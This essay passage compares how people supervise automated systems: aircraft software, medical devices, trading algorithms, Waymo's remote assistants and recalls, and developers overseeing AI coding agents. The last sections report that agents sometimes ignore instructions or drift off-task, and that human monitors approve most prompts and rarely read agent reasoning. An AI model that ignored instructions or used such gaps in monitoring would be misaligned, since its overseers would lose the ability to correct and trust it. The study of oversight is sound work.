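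This reasoning sounds like Boeing's before 2018, but this fault takes away some of the pilots' help at a busy moment, whereas MCAS actively counteracted pilots' control inputs. Pilots also know about this fault. *Boeing faces potential 737 Max 10 delay as FAA reviews software issue* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing told all 737 operators about it in August 2026 and reminded them of the procedure for turning the guidance back on. Boeing is also working on a permanent repair.

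The weak point was the delay in warning other airlines. The Canadian airline WestJet reported the fault after a flight in November 2024, but Boeing didn't tell its other customers for nearly two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*. Pilots at those airlines couldn't be expected to compensate for a fault they didn't know about.

Ostrower reports that American carriers refused for years to install the newer software because they were worried about glitches, and kept a version that was nearly a decade old. An airline, as the deployer, can therefore reject an update even though it can't write one. It loses that choice when an airworthiness directive requires the update, or when it flies a new model that needs the latest software, as the MAX 7 and MAX 10 do.

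Some corrections are much slower. A safety device in the 737 MAX's engines can let smoke into the cockpit or cabin after a bird strike. In November 2024 an FAA review board considered requiring different take-off procedures until a repair was ready, but chose to rely on a software change instead. FOD News, a trade site, reports that the whole fleet isn't expected to have the change before mid-2028. The NTSB has urged the FAA to make sure crews know about the smoke in the meantime.

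### Medical devices

Supervision of medical software varies by device, with no single obvious equivalent of the pilot. A radiologist may examine the scan a program analyzed and disagree with its result. A person with diabetes whose pump adjusts insulin automatically relies on alarms while asleep. Manufacturers learn of trouble mostly from complaints, and in the United States they must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days of hearing about them.

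Only the manufacturer may change a medical device's software. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company generally needs the FDA's permission before releasing it. The agency aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. That wait is tolerable for a new thermometer but inconvenient for a company that wants to retrain an AI program every few months as new scans arrive. It can also leave hospitals using a worse version than the one the company has ready.

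Congress responded in December 2022 by giving the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. With such a plan, a company describes future changes when it first applies for permission to sell the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes later without another application. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024, asks for a plan in three parts:

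| Part of the plan | What the company must set out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends to make, and whether they will reach every device or differ between hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain the program, test the result and release the update, including what would count as a failed test |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks |

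Suppose a program looks for bleeding on brain scans. Its maker plans to retrain it twice a year on scans from more hospitals, and promises to release a new version only if it detects at least 90 per cent of the bleeds in a fixed test. The plan would cover retraining on more scans, but the maker would have to apply again to teach the program to look for tumours, because the device would then have a new purpose.

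The reliability of the test depends on how many scans with bleeding it includes. If it has 200, a new version that detects 87 per cent of bleeds has about one chance in eight of reaching the 90 per cent needed to pass by luck. A version that detects 92 per cent has about the same chance of failing. With 2,000 such scans, both mistakes become very rare. An FDA reviewer who approves the plan without asking about the number of scans therefore doesn't know how often the test will give the wrong result.

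Mindell argues that people exercise judgment in advance, and these plans formalize that. The regulator judges the procedure once, and the company then applies it to each update on its own. This works for improvements that someone can describe beforehand, but it does little for a surprise like the clothes shop's courier codes, which no one would have listed in the plan.

Most AI devices now in use probably don't have an approved plan. The FDA's public list of AI devices had already passed 1,000 when the guidance became final, and had more than 1,200 by July 2025. A few companies got plans approved before then, but the great majority of the first 1,000 devices went through the ordinary process.

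### Recalls of medical software

Medical device recalls in the United States include corrections as well as removals, so a recall often leaves the device where it is and can consist of a software update. In 2024 the FDA gave its most serious classification to the recall of a Tandem Diabetes Care phone app that people used to monitor and control their insulin pumps. A fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra communication drained the pump's battery, stopping the pump from working. Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries by mid-April of that year.

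Tandem fixed the problem with a new version of the app, and users had to make sure they had installed it. A patient has a phone notification, among many others, whereas the airlines flying the A320 had professional engineers and a legal deadline.

The best recent figures on AI medical devices in general come from a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues. They examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement.

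Roughly one device in 16 had been recalled, and those devices had been recalled three times each on average. AI did not necessarily cause every fault, because the FDA's list includes entire scanners with many other parts. The other 890 devices did not necessarily work well, because a recall starts with somebody noticing a problem. If a program misses a small bleed and the radiologist misses it too, there may never be a complaint. The early recalls suggest that testing before sale misses many problems that are then found in the first year of use, which is a reason to watch a device most closely when it is new.

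### Trading systems

A trading program can do damage before a person has read the first alarm, so European Union rules assign much of the supervision to other software. The main rules, in force since 2018, are in RTS 6, a European Commission regulation for firms that trade by algorithm.

Before an order leaves the firm, a program must check it against limits on the order's price, its value, the number of shares and the number of messages the firm sends to the exchange. The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself before it switches off and waits for a member of staff to turn it on again. The clothes shop had no such limits. If its service had stopped after 200 refunds that night and waited for the engineer, the shop would have paid out about £8,000 by mistake instead of £24,000.

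While the program trades, the trader in charge of it and someone from an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time. Their system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, though Knight Capital's software made about 7,400 trades every five seconds.

The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its orders that haven't yet gone through. The firm's compliance staff must either be able to use it or be in constant contact with somebody who can. The kill function doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever the program bought before someone used it.

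After testing, a person chosen by a trading firm's senior management has to authorise the first use of each new algorithm and any substantial update. The firm must at first run the algorithm with cautious limits on how much it can trade and where, much as online services release software in stages. Because no regulator has to approve each algorithm, a firm can correct a faulty program the same day, which an aircraft manufacturer could hardly do, but the person who approves the change works for the company that wants to make money from it.

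### Registering the people who write the algorithms

American regulators have gone further in one respect, by regulating the programmers. Since January 2017 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has required people to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares. Those who supervise this work day to day must register too. Both groups have to pass an exam on trading rules, as human traders do.

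Sheridan's scheme did not count designers as supervisors. FINRA's rule requires some of them to register, as traders do, on the sensible ground that they decide how the program will trade. A junior programmer who carries out a lead developer's instructions need not register.

Under FINRA's notice on the rule, a change to the strategy's logic is significant, as is a change of benchmark, such as a new share index, but a change of data supplier generally isn't. This distinction is reasonable for deciding who needs an exam, but it is a poor guide to which changes are dangerous, as the clothes shop's courier codes showed.

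Registration makes it easier to find out who was responsible for an algorithm, and it should stop programmers from breaking market rules through ignorance. It probably does less to prevent ordinary software faults. Knight's technician, for example, missed one of eight servers during an installation, a mistake that a colleague's check could have caught.

### Citigroup's mistaken order, May 2022

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulate British banks, fined the bank £61.6 million in May 2024 and described what happened after the error.

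Citigroup had two kinds of limits. Hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, stopped $255 billion of the basket. The other limits produced warnings. A pop-up window listed 711 of them, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss the whole list without reading it, and did. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day.

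The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, before the trader noticed and cancelled the order less than half an hour later. Share prices fell sharply in several European countries, and Citigroup lost about $48 million.

The hard blocks stopped 57 per cent of the mistaken order, and the 711 warnings stopped none of it. The trader then cancelled nearly all of the rest, which was possible only because the algorithm was selling slowly rather than all at once.

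The regulators criticised the bank for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. Checking each piece separately isn't enough when a program divides a huge order into small ones. Similarly, each of the clothes shop's 600 mistaken refunds was below the £100 limit.

Banks reasonably object to turning every warning into a block, because a limit low enough to catch every mistake would also stop some very large trades that customers want to make. RTS 6 deals with this by allowing exceptions, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. This is a much better safeguard than a pop-up, because the person who made the mistake can't also approve the order. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every prompt and, like a trader shown a pop-up, can approve their own mistakes.

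Hard limits suit trading because refusing an order usually leaves the firm no worse off. An aircraft can't safely stop halfway through a flight. MCAS was also software that limited what people could do, and it acted on a false reading from one sensor. Whether a program should be able to overrule a person therefore depends on what happens when the program is wrong.

| | Aircraft | Medical devices (US) | Share trading (EU and US) |
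|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | Pilots in flight; manufacturers and regulators across the fleet | Clinicians and patients; the manufacturer, through complaints | The trader in charge and a separate risk team, with automatic alerts |
| Who may change the software | The manufacturer and its suppliers; airlines choose among approved versions | The manufacturer | The trading firm or its supplier; in the US, lead developers must register |
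| Who approves a change | The aviation regulator | The FDA, for each significant change or in advance through a plan | A person chosen by the firm's senior management |
| How fast a correction arrives | Three days for nearly all affected A320s, once ordered; two years for MCAS after the first crash | Often months if the FDA must review it; sooner under a plan; then users may have to install it | Seconds to cancel open orders; a repair can follow the same day |

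## How are driverless cars supervised?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over from the software. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, but the taxis that Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs in American cities carry only passengers, who can ask a car to pull over but can't drive it. Waymo supervises its cars through remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance, engineers who update the software, and managers who decide where the cars may go. Regulators can also step in. In 2025 some of the cars began driving past stopped school buses, and in 2026 others drove into closed freeway lanes. Both problems recurred after Waymo updated the software to fix them.

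### Remote assistance, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car turns a corner and a removal van is blocking its lane. The van may be about to leave, or it may stay for an hour. The car's software classifies the scene as uncertain and requests help, but stays in control of the driving. Waymo's system sends the request to an available assistant trained for that type of question. The assistant views the scene on a screen and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path round the van. The software checks the suggestion against what the car's sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. The assistant returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

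Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, so if Waymo still had about 70 assistants on duty, there would have been one for every 64.

Other companies use similar arrangements. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told the US senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless lorries pull off the road safely if no assistant answers. Waymo told the senator in a letter sent the same day that about half of its assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American staff deal with collisions and the police. Waymo also said that a car that requests help usually resolves the situation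 itself before anyone answers.

Information takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American staff, and about 250 milliseconds for the staff abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could be dangerous if someone in the Philippines were steering. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. When staff answer a question about a parked van, a 250-millisecond delay matters little because they need several seconds to look and reply.

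At some companies, remote staff can move a car as well as give it advice. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but by February it had used the tool only in training.

Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so they avoid the long, dull watch that wore down Mackworth's volunteers. Their work is closer to answering approval prompts. Waymo judges them on accuracy and speed, so they have a reason to hurry, but an assistant who makes a mistake must retrain before returning to live work.

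A car can act on an assistant's mistake. In a case the NTSB is investigating in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, according to Markey's office. Waymo and its competitors had all assured the senator that their cars would reject unsafe advice. The cars can do this well when, for example, a cyclist rides into the suggested path, but they have little to check the advice against when they asked for help because their software couldn't interpret the scene.

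The larger weakness is that remote assistants get involved only when the car's software requests help. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and no assistant sees the mistake.

### How many people does a fleet need?

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to reveal how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it said that requests per mile had fallen over time. A rough calculation with invented figures can still show how staffing works:

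people fully occupied = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

If 3,000 cars each send one request for help an hour and each takes a minute to answer, the requests fully occupy 50 people. With 70 people on duty and requests arriving at random, standard queueing formulas suggest that only about one request in 200 would have to wait, so the service would look generously staffed on an ordinary day.

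| Situation | Requests per minute | People fully occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 50 | 50 |
| Ten times as many requests from 1,000 of the cars | 200 | 200 |
| Ten times as many requests from all 3,000 | 500 | 500 |

In the worst case, 500 requests would arrive in the first minute. Seventy people could answer 70 of them, leaving 430 cars waiting. Ordinary days would also keep more staff busy as the fleet grows. At the same rate of requests, 4,488 cars would occupy 75 people, so Waymo must either hire more staff or make the cars request help less often.

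On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. A photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows one of the Waymo cars that stopped in the road. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

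If every one of those 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, the work would have taken about 117 hours. The 20 of the 70 assistants who are free at any time in the invented example could have done it in just under six hours. The cars requested help at only some of the junctions, so the total was probably manageable. Presumably, too many cars needed help with the same problem at the same moment. Staffing based on an average day assumes that cars need help independently of one another, which isn't true during a power cut.

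Keeping 500 people on duty would solve the problem, but about 450 of them would have nothing to do on most days. Waymo instead changed the software to give cars information about power cuts, so they send fewer requests to staff when crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. This is much cheaper, but people check fewer of the crossings.

Adding more assistants can't resolve every stoppage, because advice can't move a car with a flat battery. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco have run out of battery and needed towing, and that the worst gridlock came on 4 July 2026.

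### Why a software update counts as a recall

A car recall, like a recall of a medical device, can consist of a software update. In American law, a recall means that a manufacturer has found a safety defect and must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it at no charge to the owner. The law covers defects in how a vehicle performs as well as in its parts, so software that drives a car dangerously counts as a defect. Companies often call such recalls voluntary because NHTSA didn't order them, but the duty to report a known safety defect applies without an order.

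A company may have installed an update on every car before it files the recall. The filing still puts a dated description of the fault and the remedy on public record, and NHTSA can hold the company to it. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road, and Waymo restricted driving in bad weather the same day. Waymo then filed a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads Waymo's cars might slow down for deep water without stopping. The filing included only the weather restrictions as an interim remedy, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the full remedy.

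American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a company can install a software update without NHTSA's prior approval. NHTSA investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. An aviation regulator would have to approve the update before it was installed.

The European Union, Japan and many other countries apply a different rule, UN Regulation 156, which dates from 2020. It requires a carmaker to hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its software update process. The carmaker must record which software each type of vehicle has, identify the vehicles that will get an update, and check that the update is compatible with their other parts. It must also assess whether the update affects safety or any feature that the authorities have approved. If an approved feature changes, the authorities may have to approve it again before the update goes out.

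The regulation also requires companies to protect against tampering and to tell owners what an update does. If a wireless update fails halfway, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or go into a safe state. These rules are sensible for delivering software and would help investigators work out which cars had which version. But they don't establish that the new version drives better, and a company could follow them all and still deliver one that drives past school buses.

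### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the failures to software released on 20 August 2025 that used a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

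The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report of the Atlanta incident led the agency to open an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

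Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such incidents were becoming more frequent. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix before the next scheduled version, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The fleet had run with the fault for eight weeks after the first known incident. Police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

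The Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses and kept its own count, listed 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend the service at school times, saying the repair was sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software.

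The repair wasn't enough. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the district had recorded 23 violations and that they had continued after the recall. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January, among others.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", a formal review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's filing, which puts "a majority" after 17 November 2025, the completion date in Waymo's recall report. The filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

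NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after the repair shows that the repair didn't end the problem. It doesn't show how much the repair helped, because the repaired software has driven much further than the faulty version did. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have covered about 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the repair was complete. It was driving over four million miles a week by February, so at an average of three million it would have covered 57 million miles in the 19 weeks between the repair and the end of March. Even if the repair had halved the rate of incidents, there would have been about three after it for every two before.

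The later incidents may also have had other causes. In Austin, for example, an assistant gave wrong information, which no change to the car's predictions would have corrected. Waymo told reporters that it had since made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

Keeping the cars away from schools at the start and end of the day would have prevented many of these incidents, even before anyone found the cause. Waymo had a reasonable case against doing this, because some passengers would have switched to human drivers, and by Waymo's own figures its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. But the school district was asking for only a few hours a day, while the repair was still unproven. Waymo could have agreed until its cars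 had gone a few months without illegally passing a stopped school bus.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo was quicker to restrict its cars on freeways. In April 2026, six of them drove past signs closing the ramps to freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on one day. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The next day, a safety committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers had dealt with the causes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which was filed on 17 June for 3,871 cars and gives this history, the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

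Remote staff could do little about either failure. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't request help with it. A car avoiding a hazard at 65 miles an hour travels about 145 metres in five seconds, so a reply from remote staff would probably come too late. Passengers could do little either. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," one of them told The Washington Times (2026).

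Waymo installed an update from 16 to 29 June. According to the amended recall report, the update helped cars recognise construction zones, give them more priority and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had already entered a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

It is hard to tell from two weeks without an incident whether such a repair has worked. The 13 incidents in April and May fell on only three of 38 days. At that rate, two weeks would pass without an incident about a third of the time even if the update had done nothing.

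The incidents resumed, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Around the same time, another car tried to pass highway police who were slowing the traffic behind them, and a driver's video of it spread on social media.

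On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to ban its cars from the state's freeways. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had continued despite Waymo's corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too. It had offered freeway rides in five of its areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

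Later that month Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already installed an update for that. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software fix for that problem yet, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

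### What each layer noticed and could do

| Layer | How it learned of trouble | What it could do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | Requests from the cars | Answer within seconds | Couldn't see mistakes the car hadn't recognised; one gave wrong information about a school bus |
| Engineers | Records of incidents across the fleet | Change every car in about two weeks, once they had a repair | Incidents continued after both updates |
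| Waymo's managers | Reports from their own staff and complaints from outside | Stop freeway driving within a day | Refused to restrict school hours; reopened freeways in June |
| Regulators | News reports, a school district's letter, the company's filings | Demand information, require a better remedy, ban freeway driving | NHTSA questioned the school-bus repair almost a year after Waymo completed it |

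Each layer was better at one part of the job. Remote staff responded fastest but saw the least. Engineers could change how every car behaved, but they had to understand the fault first, and in both cases they seem to have understood only part of it. Restricting the cars doesn't require understanding the fault, so it is the safest response while the cause is uncertain. But the company loses rides and passengers lose time, so there is constant pressure to lift the restriction.

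People outside Waymo also noticed many of the problems. The school district's cameras were especially useful because they recorded the buses whether or not the car's software had registered a problem. Waymo could reasonably ask other districts for similar footage and compare it with its own records to see how many incidents its monitoring misses.

Waymo could end its earlier restrictions itself, but it can't end the California ban without the department's agreement. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban is the second halt in the state in a year. In June, the company judged its own repair and resumed freeway driving when it was satisfied. The new restriction is part of Waymo's permit, and the department decides when the cars can return to California's freeways.

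## How do people supervise AI agents?

Waymo divides the supervision of its cars among remote staff, engineers and managers, but an AI agent often has a single supervisor, the person who gave it the task. That person may set the agent's limits, approve its plan, watch it work and check the result, all in one afternoon. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from programmers, who took up agents first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's API in early 2026. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

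### Interviews with 17 developers

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on hour-long interviews with 17 software developers who used agents at work. The researchers, all at Microsoft, held the interviews in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work.

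Some supervision happens before the developer describes a task. Developers write standing instructions for the agent, choose what it may do without asking, and forbid certain actions. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Others put in much less effort, and one used the default settings.

Developers also plan the task with the agent. They break it into pieces small enough to test separately, argue over drafts of the plan, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves. One developer started doing this after an agent left alone on a project made an important technical decision in one part and, hours later, a conflicting one in another. The hard part is knowing how much detail to give. If a developer describes a journey from X to Y with a break at T, an agent may write a program that handles only that journey, while an experienced programmer would add a setting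 for the length of the break.

Real-time monitoring means reading the agent's actions and stated reasoning as it works, and stopping it if it goes wrong. The developers rarely did this, and most never chose to look at the reasoning. They relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as an abnormally long run. One developer found that redirecting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

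Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers monitored so little because they had already divided the work into small tasks. An agent finishes a small task quickly, and the developer can check the result at the end. If that is right, the developers had done earlier work to reduce the need to watch, rather than simply stopped paying attention.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. How closely they looked depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review is hard because the developer didn't write the code and understands it only superficially. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. When the agent fixes a fault, it may also change something else, so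 the developer has to review the code again.

To get through all this, the developers took four shortcuts:

| What they rely on | What they skip | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | Checking what the agent actually did | The agent departs from the plan |
| Passing tests | Reading the code | Nobody wrote a test for the fault |
| A quick look at summaries and changes | A line-by-line review | The fault is small, or the summary omits it |
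| Trust in the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Judging the work themselves | The agent is wrong and they can't tell |

The last one seems the most dangerous. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Comparing two answers is better than relying on one, but two models trained on similar material can easily make the same mistake.

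The study calls these shortcuts necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, though interviews can't show how many faults each shortcut lets through. The sample is narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, 13 had programmed for at least seven years, and most had little reason to worry about the cost of running agents. The researchers acknowledge that their four categories were shaped by their questions about what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. The finding about monitoring is the most likely to be out of date, because these developers handed over small tasks. Agents now often take on much longer ones, which give a supervisor more to watch but also more time to do something else.

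### Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's figures come from actual use of Claude Code, its programming agent, rather than from self-reports. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

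Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change in supervision strategy. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Under this interpretation, people who stop approving each action are still actively monitoring the agent.

The figures fit that reading, but they fit others too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles, but the increase is four turns in every hundred, and experienced users still don't interrupt 91 of every hundred turns.

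Many of those interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14 per cent, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to give context or a correction in about 3 turns out of 100.

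The two averages may not describe the same sessions. Experienced users might interrupt only 5 per cent of turns, the same as beginners, in the 40 per cent of sessions where they approve everything automatically. If all sessions have about the same number of turns, they would then need to interrupt about 12 per cent of turns in the other sessions to average 9 per cent. All the extra interruptions would come from people who were still approving actions by hand. A separate interruption rate for the automatic sessions would show whether this is the case.

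Experience may not be the cause either. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The number of interruptions doesn't by itself measure how closely people are watching an agent, because it also depends on how well the agent performs. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may fall because a better agent needs less correction, or rise because the agent is doing badly.

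The data don't show neglect, though. The 17 developers had moved much of their effort into plans, tests and later review, which counts of approvals and interruptions don't include. Giving up approvals may also reduce safety only slightly, since people answering prompts in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers let most dangerous commands through. "A change of strategy" is therefore probably right, but "active monitoring" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's study, jellyfishresearch reports that in more than 80 per cent of long-running turns, people were not closely involved.

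Agents also stop by themselves to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it seeks approval or confirmation before acting. This helps a supervisor who isn't watching, but an agent doesn't ask when it is confident and wrong, and a Waymo car's requests for assistance have the same weakness. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

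For other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes identified a person where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

### What an agent has in place of code

A company that uses an agent can change its standing instructions, its tool permissions, and the tests its work must pass, but can't edit the language model inside it. The instructions, permissions, and tests shape what the agent does on every later task, so they do much of what code does in ordinary software.

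Suppose the clothes shop replaced its refund program with an agent:

| In the refund program | In the agent | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| The line that reads the courier's code | An instruction to pay once the courier records the parcel as returned | The model usually follows the instruction |
| The £100 limit | A permission under which the payment system refuses anything larger | Other software enforces it |
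| A trial on last year's requests | The same trial, repeated after each change to the instructions or the model | Staff compare the results and act on failures |

When the courier changes its codes, someone at the shop still has to rewrite the agent's instruction to require a scan at the warehouse, add a test with a printed label but no parcel, and check that the agent now waits. That person may be the customer-service manager and may never write any code. The work is still adaptive maintenance, as the programmer's repair was, and Lehman's law of continuing change applies to instructions as well as code.

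Some of the developers in the interviews already worked this way. One called the file of base instructions "the most important asset" and was constantly maintaining and improving it. Another imagined going further. If people could guarantee that the tests captured everything a product's designers wanted, they could let the agent rewrite the program whenever the requirements changed and never read the code. They would maintain the tests instead of the program. That guarantee is hard to give, because the tests would have to cover faults that nobody has thought of.

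A computer carries out a line of code as written, even when the line is wrong, but an agent may follow an instruction one day and ignore it the next. One developer said that agents sometimes "go on a tangent". The model's developer can also release a new version that responds differently to the same instruction, so the shop would have to repeat its trial after every update. An instruction is therefore a poor way to enforce a limit that must always hold, such as the £100 cap, which belongs in the payment system.

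The people who use an agent can't always do this upkeep themselves. One developer's company had left the set-up to another team, who probably chose the model too, and the developer saw only the results. It is unknown how much of a supervisor's time goes into instructions, permissions and tests. The interviews show that some people take this work seriously, but they don't include hours to compare with the time spent on review.

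### Four conditions for stepping in

Most agents have a stop button. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society research institute, July 2026), Passi and Singh argue that the button is of little use without three other things. Users need adequate *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. They need sufficient *observation* of its actions, including the steps between the request and the result. They need meaningful *control*, such as limits on the tools and data it can use. Users need all three for timely *intervention*, which includes pausing the agent, redirecting it and undoing its work.

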